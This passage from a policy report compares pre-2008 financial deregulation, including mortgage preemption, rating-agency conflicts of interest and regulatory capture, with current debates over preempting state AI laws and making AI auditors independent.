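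*The Preemption Effect*, a University of North Carolina study by Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), applied this reasoning to about 1.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2006. It compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong lending laws. A loan counted as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinance loans. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states. For loans made afterward, they were only 14 percent lower. Loans from independent mortgage companies showed some of the same deterioration, which the researchers treated as a market trend and removed. They attributed the remaining 20 percent increase in the odds of default to the OCC's rule.

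On a loan with a 12 percent chance of default, roughly the average for this group, such an increase would raise the chance to about 14 percent. The effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, where about a quarter of borrowers fell seriously behind, was close to zero. Preemption had no clear harmful effect on home-purchase loans either. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because most state laws were stricter on refinancing, so preemption lifted fewer restrictions on purchase loans. That is plausible for purchases, but it doesn't explain the weak result for adjustable-rate refinancing.

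Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used a larger sample, nearly 7 million loans, and looked first at what lenders offered. They compared loans made in the same county in the same month to keep local swings in house prices or demand from distorting the result. After the rule, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws became about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, when about 30 percent of all loans had one. The two groups had followed similar trends in the quarters before the rule, which makes the rule a more likely cause.

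National banks also began lending to riskier customers. Their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 41 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers. When the economists added states without lending laws as a further check, the fall shrank to about 10 points, so much of the apparent change in borrowers had causes other than preemption. The effect on prepayment penalties also shrank but remained significant.

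The rule may also have affected lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors made about 5 percent more interest-only loans and 6 percent more adjustable-rate loans, neither of which the state laws directly restricted. These competitors' complex loans were also about 5 percent more likely to default. The economists found no similar pattern where national banks had a small share. They interpret this as a race to the bottom but acknowledge that competition does not vary randomly across counties.

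If they are right, the North Carolina estimate may be too low. It is based on the assumption that the OCC had no effect on the worsening record of independent mortgage companies, but part of that worsening could have been a response to competitors newly freed from state rules.

Both studies cover only loans that private firms had packaged into securities, so they provide little evidence about loans that banks kept. The North Carolina sample leaves out any loan that had ended before December 2006, including early foreclosures. Nearly a quarter of the loans in its source data came from California. Neither study estimates how much smaller the crisis would have been without the rule. Independent mortgage companies, which always had to follow state law, had higher default odds than national banks in every category that Ding and colleagues examined.

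The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency created after the crisis, later wrote in its *Update on state laws on lending to businesses* that federal moves against state mortgage laws had proved "catastrophic". The studies support the more modest conclusion that preemption made some lending riskier and removed protections that had been working, but that plenty of bad lending took place without it.

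### Congress moves in both directions

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave states more power over banks. The OCC can now set aside a state consumer finance law only in limited circumstances, chiefly when the law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes" with their powers. The OCC must generally decide case by case and base its decision on substantial evidence. Subsidiaries of national banks lost their exemption from state consumer finance laws. The CFPB sets minimum standards for mortgages across the industry, and states may set stricter ones.

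The OCC yielded reluctantly. In July 2011 it issued a rule that left its earlier decisions in place and, as McCoy and Engel point out, did not mention the new test of significant interference. The Treasury Department had objected weeks earlier that the OCC was interpreting the law as if it did not contain that test.

For swaps, by contrast, Congress kept federal preemption and extended it. A Senate bill of November 2009, listed in the Congressional Record's index under *Commodities Futures Modernization Act*, would have ended the preemption of state gambling and bucket-shop laws, but Congress kept that clause. Under the current statute, the U.S. Code's *Commission operations*, a swap also "shall not be considered to be insurance", and no state may regulate it as insurance. In its brief, the CFTC argues that Dodd-Frank also ended the states' shared authority over swaps traded off exchanges,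 though the agency was defending its own powers in that case.

States therefore have less power over swaps today than they had before the crisis. But Dodd-Frank also required dealers to report their swaps and to send many of them through clearinghouses and exchanges. Congress evidently did not see preemption itself as the mistake, since it accepted preemption where it was writing detailed federal rules for a national market and cut it back where state law had protected consumers better than federal regulators had.

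### Attempts to preempt state AI laws

The first major proposal to preempt state AI laws included no such federal rules. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulated AI. Like the CFMA, the moratorium spared laws of general application. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

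In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, examined a leaked draft of the order and doubted that courts would accept one of its main theories, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The issue returned to Congress in June 2026 with a draft Great American AI Act.

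The comparison with the CFMA is this report's own inference from how the two measures are written. The CFMA removed state law from a fast-growing field without putting comparable federal duties in its place, and the moratorium would have done the same. The moratorium would have gone further in one respect, because it would have blocked laws written for AI, while the CFMA blocked old laws written for something else. For example, a moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing the law it passed in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

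That makes the OCC's rule the closer match, since it too displaced recent laws aimed at a specific danger. But the OCC exempted some lenders while their competitors remained subject to state rules, which is how a race to the bottom could spread. A moratorium would exempt every AI developer at once, so that part of the mortgage evidence does not carry over. The relevant finding is that the exempted lenders themselves took more risk.

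### The case for a national rule

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), urged Congress to preempt state laws before a patchwork of conflicting rules developed. Their case resembles the OCC's. AI systems are sold nationwide, and a large company can more easily afford lawyers to handle fifty states' rules than a new one can.

The argument for blocking state rules is stronger for AI than it was for mortgages in one respect. A mortgage is tied to a house in a particular state, so Georgia's law mainly affected Georgia. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If California regulates how that model is built, people in Texas get a model shaped by rules they never voted for. The argument is weaker for laws on how a business, such as a hospital or an employer, uses AI, because a state can regulate those uses within its own borders.

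Supporters of preemption also point to airlines. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them. Fares fell and many more people flew. Without that bar, states could have brought back, one by one, the controls Congress had just removed.

But Congress kept strict federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots when it deregulated fares. Competition protects customers fairly well from high prices, but not from crashes. State experiments, which a national ban would have prevented, also helped make the case for reform. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the federal fare system, and their lower prices were among the best evidence that the system was keeping fares high.

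The airline and swaps examples both count against a blanket objection to preemption, but preemption that leaves a gap in regulation is still objectionable. Even a federal rule may not fill that gap. The OCC replaced the state laws with general standards that borrowers had few ways to enforce, and it had reasons not to upset the banks it supervised. A federal AI law that replaced California's reporting duties with a broad promise of responsible development would have the same weakness.

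A middle course would displace state law only on subjects that federal law regulates, and only once the federal rules are in force. Companies would get uniform rules for training and testing models, and states would keep their powers over matters that Congress had not regulated. Because an agency may leave its powers unused, as the Federal Reserve did with mortgages, states would keep their own laws until the federal rules took effect.

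Three major AI proposals were before Congress in December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Dodd-Frank made a similar arrangement for mortgages, setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. The AI proposals would avoid the OCC's mistake, but they wouldn't give developers the single national standard that Frazier and Thierer want.

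## Industry influence over the rules and the regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker serves the regulated industry instead of the public. A bad decision does not prove capture, because regulators also fail through ignorance, lack of staff or honest error. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. Companies can also improve a rule by giving lawmakers information they lacked.

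In 1971 the economist George Stigler described capture as a way for established firms to obtain strict rules that keep out competitors. Later scholars added cases in which firms weaken or prevent rules. Financial companies before 2008 mostly wanted weaker rules.

### Lobbying and campaign money

According to Born, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis. People and political committees connected to the sector gave more than $1 billion to federal campaigns. Sunlight Foundation's *They Frankly Own The Place* (2009) uses a broader definition of the sector that includes insurance and real estate, and reports lobbying spending of $177 million in 1997 and $459 million in 2008.

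These sums reflect the industry's effort, but they don't establish whether it succeeded. The economists Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra examined 51 financial bills from 2000 to 2006 and report in *Making Friends* (Finance & Development, 2011) that bills to tighten regulation were about a third as likely to become law as bills to loosen it. Legislators were more likely to vote for deregulation when the affected firms had lobbied more heavily, and when a lobbyist working on the bill had once worked for the legislator. Where lobbyists already had such connections, extra spending achieved little.

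The link between lobbying and legislators' votes is well documented, but its cause is uncertain. Firms did not have to disclose how much they spent on each bill, so Igan and Mishra had to make assumptions about those amounts. A legislator and a former aide who became a lobbyist may have agreed about regulation all along. Igan and Mishra also could not tell whether lobbyists were seeking favors or supplying useful information. In related work, they found that the lenders that lobbied most heavily made riskier loans and fared worse in the crisis, which fits the first explanation better. Their figures on votes may understate the industry's influence, because they leave out changes that lobbyists won in a bill's text before the vote.

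### Choosing a regulator

A financial company could often choose its federal regulator by changing its charter or the kind of bank it owned. Greenspan praised this arrangement in 1994, arguing that regulators' fear of losing institutions had "inhibited excessive regulation". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor".

In December 2006, Countrywide chose the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions and their parent companies, as its regulator. A briefing paper for a July 2006 meeting between Countrywide and the OTS described the agency's regulation of parent companies as "not as intrusive as that of the Federal Reserve". The commission concluded that this was part of the agency's appeal to Countrywide.

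Countrywide's motive for switching to the OTS is therefore well documented, but the effect of the switch is less clear. Born blames weak OTS supervision for the enormous volume of risky loans that Countrywide made, but much of the dangerous lending came before the switch, under other regulators. The company's executives had recognized by September 2004 that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences".

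AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) because it owned a savings bank. The agency agreed to supervise the whole group but missed the danger in AIG's credit default swaps. John Reich, a former OTS director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that an agency like his supervising AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant". The case is good evidence that a company can end up with a regulator too weak for the job, but poor evidence of capture, since even an independent agency could have failed for lack of expertise.

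Senate investigators found something closer to capture in the Office of Thrift Supervision's (OTS) oversight of Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings institution. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*, the investigators concluded that OTS officials ignored their responsibilities when oversight conflicted with protecting their "constituent", the bank. Like the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the OTS depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act.

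### Rating agencies paid by the firms they rated

To create a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of loans and divided the income into slices. Investors in the top slice received their money first and took losses last, so the slice could earn a triple-A rating even if many of the loans were risky. That rating mattered because many pension funds could buy only highly rated securities and because regulators let banks hold less capital against them.

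The bank selling the security chose the rating agency and paid its fee. Moody's, one of the three big agencies, told the SEC in 2003 that this model had "two intrinsic conflicts of interest" because issuers paid for the ratings and also supplied some of the information behind them. Under this model, the agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to figures presented at a 2008 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

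The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, from a 2017 settlement with Moody's, describes how commercial pressure affected one of the company's rating standards. Moody's published the maximum expected loss for each rating. In March 2004, an internal memo warned that the company might be unable to compete in synthetic collateralized debt obligations, which were bets on mortgage securities and other debt, under its current triple-A standard. The next month, a committee allowed analysts to use a looser limit, the geometric mean of the limits for triple-A and the next grade down.

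Suppose the published limit for triple-A is an expected loss of $1 on every $10,000 and the limit for the next grade is $9. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 9, or $3. A security with an expected loss of $2 fails the published test but passes the new one, which uses $3 as the limit.

Moody's had an analytical reason for loosening its triple-A limit, which was far stricter than the default history of top-rated corporate bonds seemed to require. But in its minutes the committee also called the limit "a serious business issue", and it decided not to announce the change. Many of the banks arranging these deals learned of it, but Moody's never told investors in general.

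From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A. Only six private companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. The commission estimated that 73 percent of the mortgage-backed securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 had fallen to junk status by April 2010.

The conflict of interest explains only part of the failure of the mortgage ratings. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Companies paid for ratings on their ordinary bonds too, yet those ratings held up much better. One likely reason is that a few investment banks brought the agencies a steady stream of mortgage deals and could take them to another agency. Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, told the commission that banks threatened to do so "all of the time". Mortgage securities were also newer than corporate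 bonds, which left more room for convenient assumptions. Senate investigators concluded, according to Banker & Tradesman, that neither Moody's nor its rival Standard & Poor's had a financial incentive to be tougher.

### Staff moves and shared beliefs

Many officials moved between government and finance. Robert Rubin, who opposed Born's inquiry into derivatives in 1998, had come to the Treasury from Goldman Sachs and later joined Citigroup. After the crisis, the campaign group LittleSis counted the lobbyists for six big banks who had worked in government and found the equivalent of 40 per bank. Some of these lobbyists had helped write the CFMA as congressional staff.

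These job changes are easy to document, but they predict an official's views poorly. Gensler spent eighteen years at Goldman Sachs before entering government, and he later led the effort to regulate swaps. Greenspan believed firmly in free markets long before he ran the Fed.

Some scholars emphasize "cognitive capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's way of thinking without being bought. The law professor James Kwak, who prefers the term "cultural capture", argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, know socially or consider impressive. If every expert an official respects believes that a new financial product spreads risk, the official may sincerely believe it too.

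There is good evidence that bank regulators shared the industry's preference for a light touch. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, said the "mind-set" of the 1990s and early 2000s was that the market should police itself unless someone had already identified a problem. Richard Spillenkothen, a former head of supervision at the Fed, recalled that examiners knew early intervention might look heavy-handed or clash with the Fed's public position.

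The case that these beliefs came from the industry is much weaker. Academic economists and politicians in both parties held similar views, and examiners may have been following their own leaders rather than bankers. Investigators can trace a payment or a job offer, but they cannot easily show why an official found an argument convincing.

### Early evidence on AI

In an early study of these channels in AI policy, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Thirteen sessions were with people in congressional, research or civil society roles, mostly in the United States, and four were with experts at European or British organizations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which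 mattered most for AI.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies steer research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
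| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that the AI industry had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as some regulators had with the financial industry.

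These numbers reflect what a small group of specialists noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The sample was not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before federal preemption and an AI self-regulatory organization became major issues in Congress and the White House.

Industry spending on politics has grown since then. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington had already more than doubled in 2023, and industry employed 85 percent of them. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a small fraction of the financial sector's total in 2008, but it covers only one company. Larger technology companies spend far more, but their disclosures do not separate spending on AI from spending on other subjects.

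Money from the AI industry became more prominent in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the largest AI models. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

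The pledges to Leading the Future alone equal about half of what the financial sector gave in an average two-year election cycle before the crisis, ignoring inflation. But super PACs did not exist then, and AI donors are far more divided over regulation than derivatives dealers were in 1998.

### Would AI auditors repeat the ratings problem?

The White House accord lets each AI developer hire its own auditor, as banks hired rating agencies. The market for AI audits resembles the market for mortgage ratings more than the one for corporate bond ratings. A few developers will provide most of the work, so an auditor can't easily afford to lose one as a client, and auditors have little history to test their judgments against. Wei and colleagues also heard that auditors attend the same conferences as developers and may absorb their assumptions.

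Regulations and investment policies made a good credit rating immediately valuable, while an AI audit has no comparable legal effect yet. If Congress made a clean audit a condition for releasing a model, or a defense against lawsuits, developers would have a stronger reason to seek out lenient auditors. A stricter law could therefore worsen the conflict of interest unless it also changed who chooses the auditor.

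In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products. The final Dodd-Frank Act put off the decision until the SEC had studied it, and the SEC never set up the board.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less. Evaluators hired by AI companies would have similar incentives to the factories' auditors, although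 judging whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke.

A public agency could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a charge on all developers. It would also need to publish the standards and every change to them, so that nobody could quietly loosen a test as Moody's did. Finding independent people would be harder. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence whether they had been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

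### Capture as an argument for fewer rules

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the danger of capture, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In its version for AI, the Baptists are sincere safety advocates, and the bootleggers are large developers who profit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

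Suppose a license costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million. An open-source project that gives its model away may have no revenue. The technology writer Daniel Jeffries is among those who fear that such rules would shut out small and open-source developers.

R Street's account of the motive is plausible. Prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and several newer companies have matched the leaders, so established developers have profits to protect. Some have also asked for regulation. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate. But a company can want rules because it fears an accident, because it wants to burden competitors, or both, and outsiders cannot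 tell which from its public statements.

The computing threshold in Thomas's proposal would exempt most small developers, and one of Wei's interviewees doubted that compliance costs could matter much to companies already spending a billion dollars on training. Those costs could matter more to an open-source developer that crosses the threshold, or to a newcomer that finds a cheaper way to train a powerful model. A good rule would base duties on how dangerous a model is and keep paperwork low for developers of less dangerous models.

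The history before 2008 supports both sides of the debate, because capture can lead to weaker rules or to rules that protect established companies. Derivatives dealers used their influence to escape regulation, which supports the fear that AI companies will do the same. The history of the rating agencies supports R Street's case in one respect, because regulation gave recognized agencies both customers and protection from competitors. Government rules required investors to use ratings from agencies that the SEC recognized, and the SEC had recognized very few.

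But R Street's conclusion doesn't follow from the risk of capture alone. Much of the financial industry had lobbied for fewer rules, so such a policy can itself be a product of capture. R Street's proposed remedy, private bodies that compete to set and enforce standards, has a more specific weakness. R Street offers insurers and credit-rating agencies as models, and expects users and developers to abandon a body whose assurances prove unreliable.

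Competition lowered the standards of mortgage ratings because the bank that wanted the rating chose the agency. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a similar incentive to be lenient because lenders could choose their regulator. Competing private bodies would be safer if the people exposed to the risk chose among them, or if the bodies had to pay for their mistakes. Insurers meet the second condition better than rating agencies do, although an insurer can promise more than it can pay, as AIG did.

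### Enforcing the law that already exists

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, shares R Street's suspicion of developers that ask for regulation but wants the law enforced more strongly. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout argues that the companies' main requests (a special regulator, relief from antitrust law and preemption of state rules) would all free them from ordinary law. Teachout also argues that they could control a new regulator more easily than established institutions. Teachout would strengthen product liability, consumer protection, whistleblower suits and the right of private citizens to sue, and add safety laws.

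Teachout argues that liability prevents harm because investors won't fund a product that could bring ruinous lawsuits. This may be true for many ordinary harms, but it is less likely to be true for a catastrophe that would cost more than a developer could pay. Victims might also struggle to prove which model contributed to an attack.

Before 2008, too, having a law in place did not guarantee that regulators would enforce it. The SEC was responsible for making sure that sellers of mortgage securities told investors the truth, but its staff did not review the documents describing each new offering. Shelley Parratt, an SEC official, called this "the elephant in the room". The Justice Department settled with Moody's about a decade after the firm's ratings of these securities collapsed.

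The same failure supports Teachout's strongest proposal, dividing enforcement among federal agencies, state attorneys general and private citizens. Federal law had barred state regulators from reviewing those mortgage documents, so nobody else could step in when the SEC did not. With several enforcers, a developer that won over one regulator would still have to answer to the others. The drawback is the kind of patchwork that Frazier and Thierer warn about.
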